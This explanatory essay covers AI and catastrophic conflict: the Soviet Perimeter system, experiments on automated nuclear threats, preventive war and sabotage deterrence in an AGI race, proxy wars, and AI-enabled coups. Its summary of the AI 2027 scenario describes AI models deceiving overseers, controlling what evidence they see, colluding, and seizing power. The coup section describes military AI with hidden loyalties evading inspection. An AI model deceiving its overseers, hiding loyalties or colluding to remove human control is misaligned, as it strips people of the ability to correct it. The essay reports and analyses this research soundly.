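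Soviet insiders contradict each other about whether the automatic trigger existed. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995), a study for the Pentagon, records interviews with many of them. In December 1992 General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said that the system was in place and that a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger it without anyone pushing a button. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a weapons engineer, said that his team had designed the trigger but that Marshal Akhromeev, probably as chief of the General Staff, had rejected it on Korobushin's advice, so it was never built.

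Other accounts also conflicted. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that another general, Danilevich, said the Soviet Union had stopped work on automatic systems because they were too dangerous and unreliable. But several interviewees said it had deployed the trigger for use only in a crisis.

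In every account that describes Perimeter in operation, people have to switch it on, but the accounts differ about who acts at the end. Blair mentions a small team that carries out "certain mechanical procedures" while the rest is automatic. *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes three officers in a bunker launching the command rockets. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a study for RAND, describes an operator in the bunker making the final decision with little information beyond the system's own readings. If the last two accounts are right, Perimeter left the decision to launch with people but moved it from the country's leaders to a few officers underground.

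The United States had a similar arrangement that relied on commanders instead of machinery. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

Perimeter's present condition is known mostly through rumour. The blog Russian Defense Policy reports that the Russian general V. Yesin claimed the system still works and has even improved. Yesin added that by the time it operated, Russia could launch only the missiles that had survived the first strike. Popular accounts describe a much larger, overwhelming salvo.

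### Why the Soviet Union kept it secret

In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the title character complains that a doomsday machine is useless if nobody knows about it. Perimeter seems to have had this problem. When Blair's account appeared in 1993, The Independent reported that other specialists thought his account unlikely, though by no means impossible. Perimeter can't have done much to deter foreign governments whose own experts doubted it existed.

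Barrett suggests that Perimeter's main audience was the Soviet Union's own generals. If they were confident that retaliation would follow even after Moscow was destroyed, they had less reason to strike first or to launch on warning. Perimeter would then have allowed leaders to wait, which is the opposite of how a coercive threat works. It may also have been safer than launching on warning, because it required actual explosions. The reflected sunlight that caused the satellite's false alarm in 1983 would not have set it off.

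According to Barrett, Perimeter could cause a mistaken launch only if Russian leaders believed they were in a crisis and switched the system on. Something resembling a nuclear explosion would also have to occur near Moscow at about the time communications failed, and the operator would then have to let the launch go ahead.

A meteor could be mistaken for the explosion. About eight meteors a year explode with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT, according to figures Barrett cites. If they are spread evenly over the Earth, one should explode within 100 kilometres of Moscow about once in 2,000 years. To trigger retaliation, it would also have to coincide with a crisis and a communications failure.

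A terrorist bomb is a more serious problem because it could meet both technical conditions at once, in which case requiring both gives little protection. In Barrett's scenario, terrorists explode a nuclear weapon near Washington, and another attack hits the Moscow region two minutes later. The officer in the bunker feels the Moscow blast, sees that the line to headquarters is dead and knows nothing about Washington. The console shows that Russia is under nuclear attack, and the officer has an hour to decide whether to fire at the United States.

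### An invasion of Estonia in 2030

Perimeter was a defensive system, and Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to know whether automation could also help an aggressor. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

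In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning system detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version, the system was switched on.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. The first two used members of the public, each of whom read one version. The second experiment dropped the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would have the final say, which weakened the contrast between the two versions. The third used Members of Parliament, who read both versions in random order because there were so few of them.

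| Participants | Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to cross the line | Expected chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 12 points higher with automation | Lower with automation | About 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No clear difference | Higher with automation |
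| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No difference (about 39% in both versions) | About 9 points lower with automation | No clear difference |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed using force, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported using force, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make Russia seem more threatening and to increase support for military spending, which would have been a disadvantage for Russia. They found neither effect, perhaps because nuclear threats alarmed people even without automation.

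The MPs' answers do not fit the theory well. Automation was supposed to make people back down by convincing them that Russia would fire, but more MPs backed down from the automated threat even though they did not think Russia was more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for a machine, which nobody can reason with, and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. Both are guesses made after the results were in. The nine-point shift is also only about ten of the 117 MPs, and because each MP saw both versions, some may have realised what the researchers were comparing.

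In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects of threatening automatic nuclear retaliation "meaningful but modest" and describe automation as far from a panacea for coercion. They still think the danger is real, because a modest advantage could tempt a government that badly needs one. They advise NATO countries never to build an automatic retaliation system.

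### What nine points would cost

Even if the effect is real, automating the threat may do more harm than good. Suppose an ordinary nuclear threat makes an opponent back down in 50 per cent of crises, and an automated one in 59 per cent. The nine-point difference comes from the MPs, although a change in their opinions is not the same as a change in what a government would do. Suppose also that, once the opponent had crossed the line, a human leader would carry out the threat only 5 per cent of the time, while the machine always would.

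| Invented case | Opponent backs down | Chance of a nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|
| Leader decides | 50% | 2.5% |
| Machine decides | 59% | 41% |
| Leader secretly decides, but the opponent believes a machine does | 59% | about 2% |

Compared with the ordinary threat, threatening automatic retaliation wins nine more crises in every hundred but leads to nuclear war in about 38 more, not counting false alarms. For it to be as safe as the ordinary threat, the opponent would have to back down in 97.5 per cent of crises. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but automatic retaliation is a reasonable choice only if opponents almost always back down, and they did not come close to doing so in any of the experiments.

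The MPs' estimate of 39 per cent is also worrying because a machine that worked as described would almost certainly launch if NATO crossed the line. The MPs had read that it was switched on, yet they thought Russia would probably not fire. When opponents underestimate a threat in this way, it deters them less but remains just as dangerous.

A state could reduce the danger by letting its leader override the machine. But an opponent who knew about the override would again doubt whether the leader would allow a launch, and automation was meant to remove that doubt.

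An automatic threat also needs a trigger that sensors can detect. In the Estonian scenario, missiles and strike aircraft would set off the launch, so NATO might send ground troops instead. A broader trigger would also cover ground troops, but harmless events would set it off more often.

### Getting an opponent to believe it

In the invented example, a leader does best by only pretending to have automated, which gains the extra nine points and keeps the ability to stop. Every government that makes such a threat therefore has a reason to lie. Opponents know this, and they know that leaders dislike giving up personal control, so they may doubt the threat. The experiments avoided this problem by telling participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the claim. If only half of a real audience believed it, and the rest reacted as they would to an ordinary threat, the 12-point effect in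 the first experiment would shrink to about 6.

A state would find it hard to prove that its nuclear retaliation is automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz note that it would be unlikely to share the source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. A test launch could show that the system works but not that it is switched on during a crisis. Public statements help somewhat, because a leader caught bluffing would find it harder to make the same threat again. Intercepted messages or spies might also confirm the claim. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an opponent need not fully believe the threat, because even a modest chance that the system is real might make the opponent hesitate. This is plausible, but the experiments did not vary how certain participants were that the system was real.

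### Which states would be most tempted

A state that fears losing its leaders and communications in a first strike has the strongest defensive reason to automate, as the Soviet Union did. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that even the United States needs a dead hand. Tom Nichols of the US Naval War College criticised the idea harshly, partly because it might cause an accidental launch. A country with submarines that can survive an attack, and with several people authorised to order retaliation, has less to gain from automating. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore recommend stronger second-strike forces as the surest protection against automated threats. They also expect such forces to reduce the temptation to automate for defensive reasons.

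The temptation to use this threat offensively is greatest for a government that is losing a war and will gamble to reverse it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly suggests that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Autocrats who distrust their officers might prefer to automate launch rather than delegate authority to them, although they would also have to trust the engineers who built the system. Russia fits several of these descriptions and, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, has made no public commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. That makes it a sensible choice for the experiment but does not show that it plans to automate launch.

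According to an article in War on the Rocks, nuclear-armed states agree, at least for now, that the risk of an accidental war outweighs any benefit of automated retaliation. Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of these states would keep humans in control under pressure. Schwartz and Horowitz favour a binding treaty against automated launch, and sanctions on states caught building such systems, but concede that compliance might be impossible to verify.

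A pledge of human control is hard to check because a permitted system and a forbidden one may differ only in whether the program waits for an officer's approval. Both need sensors, communication links and a way to send launch orders. A state could show inspectors a version that requires approval and install the automatic one after they left, or keep the automatic mode switched off until a crisis. Inspectors could not rely on the memories of former officials either. Years after the Soviet Union designed Perimeter, a general and an engineer who had both worked on such systems still disagreed about whether its automatic trigger had ever existed.

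## Wars over an AI race and wars by proxy

Governments could also go to war over AI itself if one of them expected a rival's AI programme to leave it defenceless. Supplying AI to one side in a smaller war could draw them into that war too.

### Why a state might attack first

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count it among five catastrophic risks of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which for them must at least match the best humans in every kind of thinking. Both also worked on the October 2026 paper by Rendall and colleagues, which examines more closely whether such a war would happen. The argument has six premises:

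1. Someone can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other country.
3. A rival with that advantage would threaten the state's survival.
4. The rival is on its way to getting it.
5. The rival can't credibly promise not to use it.
6. An attack now would stop or delay the rival at an acceptable cost.

The first four are also the usual argument for trying to win the race. So anyone who makes that argument to the American government is also giving China most of a reason to attack. The same is true with the two countries reversed.

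A leader who accepts the first five premises still has to judge the sixth. Let *q* be the chance that the rival gains a decisive lead if left alone, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *w* the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war. If *L* is the harm of being dominated and *N* the harm of nuclear war, and lesser costs are ignored, attacking looks better than waiting when

q × s × L > w × N

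A leader who thinks domination would be half as bad as nuclear war, and who puts *q* at 40 per cent and *s* at 50 per cent, would accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 10 per cent. With *q* at 4 per cent, the limit would be 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how strongly the limit depends on a forecast about a technology that nobody has built.

Governments would struggle to make that forecast. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong, so two states may disagree about which is ahead. One side might also have been hacked without knowing it. Both could then go to war expecting to win.

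The first target in a war over AI might be in Taiwan, which China claims and which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

A race could also lead to nuclear war without anyone planning a preventive attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe one route in which large numbers of autonomous weapons, such as small drones, do great damage without obviously crossing a nuclear threshold. The victim might eventually use or threaten military force to stop them, and the conflict could then escalate to nuclear war. They also describe two familiar routes, in which AI finds hidden missiles or AI rushes or distorts decisions. Governments in a race would have less time to negotiate limits on any of these.

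### Weak points in the argument

States have considered preventive attacks more often than they have carried them out. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. An attack would be far riskier now that China can retaliate. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They also expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself in ever faster cycles.

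The second premise, that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others, may also be false. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance might require a lead of many steps, which would be hard to keep. Companies can't yet stop a determined rival state from stealing a model. Catching up may be easier than pushing ahead, and building weapons in large numbers takes time. Very rapid self-improvement could open a large gap, but it would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no government would have the advantage.

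It is also unclear whether anyone is racing. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw little government investment in the most advanced AI, and researchers still moved between countries. Rendall and colleagues add that China's public statements and behaviour don't obviously suggest that it wants to reach superintelligence first. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China. This is decent evidence against an all-out race, though it can't rule out a secret programme.

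Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to argue that racing is against a country's own interest. The numbers in the game only rank the outcomes by a country's preference.

| Outcome for one country | Usual case for racing | Counting the risks of a race | Also doubting that the lead is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
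| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the usual case, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In the last column, racing no longer pays off if the rival holds back. But it still beats holding back if the rival races (1 against 0), so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes the rival more likely to race, and that losing control of AI might be even worse than losing to the rival. They also look for ways to stop the rival from racing, including deterrence.

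### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and then Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang argue that fear of attack could prevent an AI race. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In their view, no state would try to dominate the world through superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals would have reason to do so whether or not the project was going well, since a state that kept control of such an AI could rule them, and one that lost control could endanger everyone.

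They describe a ladder of possible attacks:

1. **Espionage**, for example through developers' phones and workplace messages.
2. **Covert sabotage**, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training of a model.
3. **Open cyberattacks** on a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. **Physical attacks** on data centres or the power plants that serve them.
5. **Wider hostilities**, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

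Hendrycks and colleagues believe this kind of deterrence already exists because AI projects are easy to sabotage. A data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build and push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default, and points out that states have often sabotaged their rivals' military projects. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons, so Stuxnet is little evidence of how a nuclear power would respond.

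The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on what triggers the response. Nuclear retaliation would follow an attack that everyone would recognise, but sabotage has to come before the harm and depends on a judgement about what a data centre is being used for. A data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one running a shopping assistant.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several safeguards against mistakes. States would tell each other in advance how they would respond, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. To protect secrets, AI inspectors could examine a site's code and report only whether the site was breaking the rules. However, as with missile launchers, a rival can use the same information that reassures it to choose where to strike.

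Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that missiles may be the only threat left if AI makes computer networks much harder to hack. A state might then fire them at a site where it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model. They add that even in wartime, states with strong cyber forces have managed few very damaging cyberattacks. They also argue that every important government would have to understand and believe the threat before it could work, and that any pause would be temporary because better chips and algorithms would eventually make huge data centres unnecessary.

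Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that each side in such a standoff would want AI systems trained to defeat a powerful enemy, and that these systems might be more inclined to seek power. But a standoff would give researchers more time to make AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or a race would carry the greater risk of nuclear war, and nobody has evidence that would settle it.

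Another problem with the ladder is that a state has no reason to be deterred by sabotage it doesn't know about. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert sabotage because training often goes wrong anyway, so an attack can pass for an ordinary failure. Such sabotage can delay a project at little risk of war, but a threat has to be visible to deter, which makes it more likely to provoke retaliation.

### *AI 2027*

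*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known story about an AI race, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster.

In the story, AI enters the military gradually. In late 2026 the Pentagon hires OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, though bureaucracy slows the work. In February 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation, but they do little immediate damage because China has moved much of its computing power to one site and cut it off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August the White House has asked the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres, and hawks in Beijing want action against Taiwan, which makes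 more than 80 per cent of America's AI chips.

Each side watches the other closely. Chinese spies have worked inside OpenBrain for years, and an AI that monitors network traffic detects their theft. The American government later wiretaps OpenBrain's staff and catches the last spy. This protects the company's secrets but leaves China less able to tell how far behind it is.

After a leaked memo reveals that the newest model, Agent-4, may be working against its makers, an Oversight Committee of executives and officials takes command of the AI from the company. The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind. The story has two endings, and the committee votes 6–4 in each.

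In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it. Agent-5 controls what evidence the committee sees. In 2028 it persuades American commanders that China is preparing terrifying weapons and an AI-assisted nuclear first strike, and they agree to take humans out of the loop. China's AI makes the same case in Beijing. People are still nominally in charge but no longer have independent information on which to base an order.

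The United States and China never fight in this ending. In 2029 their AIs negotiate a peace under which a jointly designed AI replaces both, and in 2030 the new AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The military build-up contributes to the catastrophe by giving the AIs factories and robots.

In the other ending, the committee slows down and eventually shuts off Agent-4. Orders approved by the whole committee outrank those of any one leader, and every member can read the others' conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly use it to seize power. China now fears that it will fall hopelessly behind, and considers war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. By February 2028, American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese AI research by 40 per cent. OpenBrain's AI warns that continuing to race could provoke war, possibly nuclear war, but the president chooses to race.

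Sabotage is constant in *AI 2027* but deters no one. It slows China more than the United States, so it widens the American lead. Deterrence as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it requires sabotage strong enough to stop a project, but the sabotage in this scenario is only strong enough to make the weaker side desperate.

### How far to trust the story

In AXRP's August 2026 interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that a specific scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely. The dates roughly followed Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began, so even then Kokotajlo thought a later date about as likely as an earlier one. Some of the team have since turned to prevention. Rendall and colleagues list *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Thomas Larsen and others at the AI Futures Project published in July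 2026, among proposals for international limits on advanced AI or a pause in its development.

In *AI 2027*, China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026 and sends over 80 per cent of its new AI chips to a single site. This prediction now looks doubtful. Rendall and colleagues, writing that October, saw no clear public sign that China was racing to superintelligence. In the story, Washington also tightens its chip controls in 2027, but the actual trend has been towards loosening them.

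The larger dispute is about how fast AI research could go. A two-month lead would normally be trivial, and by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reasoning it should not be decisive. But by September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so two months are worth more than eight years of ordinary progress. Someone who doubts that AI research could ever go so fast has little reason to accept either the committee's dilemma or China's panic.

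### Smaller wars that draw in great powers

Research on AI and war concentrates on the great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine civil wars, wars involving smaller states, and proxy wars, in which an outside power supports local forces instead of fighting openly. They ask whether such wars matter much less for catastrophic risk than direct conflict between great powers, or whether their importance is within a factor of ten.

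Kempkey and colleagues break the risk into separate variables and judge from history and published research how AI might change each. They have two models. The first follows individual wars:

risk = number of smaller wars × share that draw in rival great powers × share of those that escalate × share that nobody manages to calm

The second concerns the general climate. It multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises, and the share of them that lead to war, by an "instability effect". An effect of 1 means smaller wars make no difference, and a higher value means they make great-power war more likely.

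| Variable | Near term | As AI advances |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers become involved on opposing sides | Somewhat likely to rise | Likely to rise |
| Their involvement leads to escalation | Somewhat likely to rise | Likely to rise |
| Ability to calm a crisis | Somewhat likely to weaken | Somewhat likely to weaken |
| Instability from changing alliances and disinformation | Somewhat likely to rise | Likely to rise |
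| Instability from testing AI weapons in smaller wars | Generally one step lower | Somewhat likely to rise |

The ratings express confidence that a variable will move in a given direction, but they don't measure the size of the change. A variable rated "likely to rise" could rise only slightly, so multiplying the ratings would not give a probability of war. Kempkey and colleagues also did not estimate the risk of direct great-power conflict, so their factor of ten remains untested. They claim only that the usual assumption of a large gap deserves more scrutiny.

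### Shared intelligence and deniability

Kempkey and colleagues suggest that AI-enabled surveillance and intelligence sharing could draw a patron, the outside power that supports a proxy, deeper into a war. A patron has little say in where the rifles it ships are fired. But if it supplies a live feed of targets that its AI has picked from satellite images, its analysts are helping to choose what the proxy attacks. The patron's rival may then hold it responsible, especially if a strike hits the rival's nuclear forces.

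On the other hand, states often use proxies because they can deny involvement, which gives both sides a way to avoid a confrontation that neither wants. Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014 and stayed below the threshold of direct conflict with NATO. It escalated in February 2022, when it gave up the pretence and invaded.

Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to make involvement in proxy wars cheaper and easier to hide, but also to erode deniability by speeding up decisions and removing some of the distance between patron and proxy. They leave open which effect will be stronger. That probably depends on the kind of help, since a patron can deny having sent some drones more easily than it can deny running a targeting service that needs its satellites every day.

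### What the Cold War record shows

The best evidence against this scenario is that dozens of proxy wars took place during the Cold War and none became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues think the risk was high, and that good crisis management and sometimes luck prevented escalation. Leaders had hours to decide, direct lines of communication, and proxies that acted with some independence, all of which AI might weaken.

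The evidence cited for a high risk is 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American warning systems between 1977 and 1984, and 58 cases in which a great power had promised to defend an ally, 41 per cent of which escalated despite the promise. Neither figure measures how often proxy wars nearly became superpower wars. A simpler and stronger argument is that the absence of a superpower war rules out a very high risk per proxy war, but not one that would be worrying over many wars. If there were 50 proxy wars and each had a 2 per cent chance of becoming a superpower war, the chance that none would do so would still be about 36 per cent (0.98⁵⁰).

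The record also looks clean partly because Kempkey and colleagues count the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other, as a near miss. Their claim that India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time is doubtful too, since in 1971 the Soviet Union backed India while the United States and China backed Pakistan.

In Kempkey and colleagues' first model, a small change matters most in how often diplomacy succeeds. Suppose there are 20 smaller wars, a quarter draw in rival great powers, a fifth of those escalate, and diplomacy stops 98 per cent of the escalations from becoming great-power wars. The expected number of great-power wars is then 0.02. If diplomacy succeeded 96 per cent of the time instead, that number would double. For greater involvement to have the same effect, half of the smaller wars would have to draw in rival powers. Kempkey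 and colleagues are less confident that crisis management will get worse than that great-power involvement will grow, and they think AI tools for early warning and communication might improve crisis management.

### Testing weapons in other people's wars

Kempkey and colleagues consider it close to certain that smaller wars also speed up the development of military AI. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea exchange lessons from the fighting, and armed drones have spread from state arsenals to insurgent groups.

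It is uncertain whether an AI race makes a great-power war more likely. If leaders think AI weapons favour the attacker, they have more reason to strike early. But cheap drones have inflicted very heavy losses on massed armoured attacks in Ukraine, and a technology that favours defenders should make war less tempting. Much of the new spending on autonomous weapons might also have happened without the war in Ukraine. The case for worrying is strongest for countries that are already rivals, such as the United States and China, because arms races between rivals have preceded war more often.

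## A small group seizing power with an AI-run military

Weapons an army buys to fight another country can also be used at home. People planning a coup, an illegal seizure of power by a small group, have normally had to win over soldiers. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask what would happen if AI made the soldiers unnecessary.

### Why rulers have needed other people

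Even dictators depend on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running. Their ability to refuse limits what a ruler can do. If AI could do all their work, a leader would no longer need their consent and could eventually do without close allies too. Forethought considers this a global danger because a coup in the country with the best AI might let its new rulers dominate other countries and stay in power indefinitely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns of loyal automated armies and bureaucracies, but it refers readers to the Forethought authors for the details, so it isn't independent support.

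The study is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. The study, published in April 2025, describes this as far beyond the AI of that time.

AI commanders could make a coup more likely to succeed even if each were as likely as a human to refuse an illegal order, because copies of one AI might all make the same decision. Suppose a coup needs ten battalion commanders to obey such an order, and each has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If copies of one AI command all ten battalions and respond identically, the chance is 80 per cent.

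The check that human soldiers provide against a power grab depends more on loyalty and habit than on law. According to Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026), American law does not let soldiers refuse an order on the grounds that it violates certain basic limits on war powers, such as the ban on wars of aggression. Davidson nonetheless thinks American troops would be very reluctant to help a president break the law, and would expect the same of their colleagues.

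### Three ways to remove the check

An AI workforce might be openly loyal to one leader before anyone plans a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, military officials buy robots during a crisis, and the head of state argues that the robots should obey the commander-in-chief. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. As a result, the robots will obey some illegal orders, and the leader no longer has to persuade soldiers to carry them out.

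A military AI system might also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the army while serving someone else, most likely an executive of the company that developed it. Inspection, which institutions rely on when they buy equipment, would fail to catch this. In 2025, this kind of deception was basic and easy to discover. Forethought fears that it will become harder to detect as AI takes over developing AI, because fewer people will see what is going on. Government inspectors might also have weaker AI than the company they were inspecting.

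Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's. They could use it to take control of military systems or build a separate force, and rivals would have no comparable AI to stop them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a similar danger, in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system.

A mild form of exclusive access already exists. In 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to its own staff and selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The partners could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools, which is roughly what Forethought recommends, but a single company decided who would get this protection.

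In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview, Davidson explains why a president might find a coup easier than a company would. A president can demand loyalty openly and claim a legitimate reason for it, whereas a company would have to keep the loyalty secret for years while outsiders developed better tests. The company would also have to extend its control across hundreds of different military systems, and Davidson is unsure that this is possible.

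### What real coups depend on

Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies seldom experience even an attempted coup, but a long democratic tradition does not rule one out. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that Chile had been a democracy for 46 years when its military overthrew President Salvador Allende in September 1973. Six months earlier, Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote from 36 to 44 per cent.

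Davidson's account of how coups succeed comes from Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so in a power struggle most try to be on the winning side. The plotters' main task is to convince everyone that they have already won. They may capture a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, or call the commanders together, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait for objections. If nobody objects, each commander has a reason to think that the others support the coup.

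Unlike in the example with ten battalions, human commanders therefore don't decide independently, and a whole army can change sides quickly. This is also why a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power. Davidson suggests that a leader might need the loyalty of only a tenth of an automated force if the rest did nothing.

Singh's theory also gives a reason to doubt that figure. When a human battalion joins a coup, other officers learn that its members support the plotters or at least expect them to win, whereas a robot battalion's joining shows only whom it was programmed to obey. A small robot force might therefore be less persuasive than a human force of the same size and have to rely more on its firepower. Forethought describes how plotters could get around this by taking over an AI adviser that most officers use and having it tell them all that the coup has broad support.

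Coup leaders also need cooperation after they seize power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually returned power to a more democratic government because so many parts of society were dissatisfied. Very advanced AI might replace the people who refused to cooperate, but that would take far more than a few automated battalions. The new rulers would need machines to run ports, hospitals and power stations, or enough surveillance to prevent resistance.

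A head of state can avoid some of these difficulties by gradually removing the limits on their own power, which political scientists call an executive coup. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. Davidson thinks mature democracies are more vulnerable to executive coups than to sudden military takeovers.

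### A president with robot brigades

Suppose that in the 2030s, during a confrontation with China, a popular American president proposes replacing some army brigades with robots. The president insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief directly, but isn't planning a coup. Several institutions could intervene before this became dangerous.

1. **The law.** Congress could pass a law requiring the robots to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. Without one, the president's lawyers could argue that direct control is legitimate. Davidson thinks a personal robot army would violate the intention of the Constitution but isn't confident that its wording forbids one.
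2. **Procurement.** Officials could refuse to buy robots until someone had specified what they would do if the president and the law conflicted. Under the 2023 rules on autonomous weapons, as summarised by the Department of War, commanders must be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and weapons must perform well under realistic conditions. However, Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that senior officials can waive a required review in cases of "urgent military need". As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through that review under the previous version of the rules.
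3. **The legislature.** Congress could refuse to pay for the brigades or demand to see their command rules. Members can also hold hearings, as Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded in June 2026 over the military's rapid adoption of AI, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. But the president's party may control Congress, and voting against new weapons is hard when war seems close.
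4. **Officers.** Generals could insist that the robots take orders only through the normal hierarchy, so that a president would need many officers to pass an order on. They could also warn Congress or resign. Each human unit that the robots replace leaves fewer officers in a position to object.
5. **The final order.** Two years later, a court rules that the president must leave office. The president calls the ruling illegal and orders the robots to surround the court and Congress. At this point the robots could refuse, the remaining human units could intervene, or someone could switch the robots off.

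A vote or a contract clause can stop the plan early on, but by the end it may take a battle. At the early stage, though, nobody has done anything wrong yet, so people who object can seem to be accusing an elected leader of planning a crime. Forethought also warns that when a country is rushing to keep up with its rivals' weapons, objections about the risk of a coup may be easy to dismiss as theoretical.

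### Cautious armies and competing suppliers

Armies are usually slow to replace equipment and wary of weapons whose behaviour they can't predict. Forethought accepts this but argues that war or competition with other countries could force them to adopt AI faster, and that a small group would need only part of an army to be automated to seize power.

The Pentagon is trying to adopt AI software quickly. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the newest models must reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. In May 2026 the Pentagon also announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). These moves weaken the claim that armies will always adopt AI slowly, but they don't show that robot brigades are close, and officers who use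 AI software can still refuse orders.

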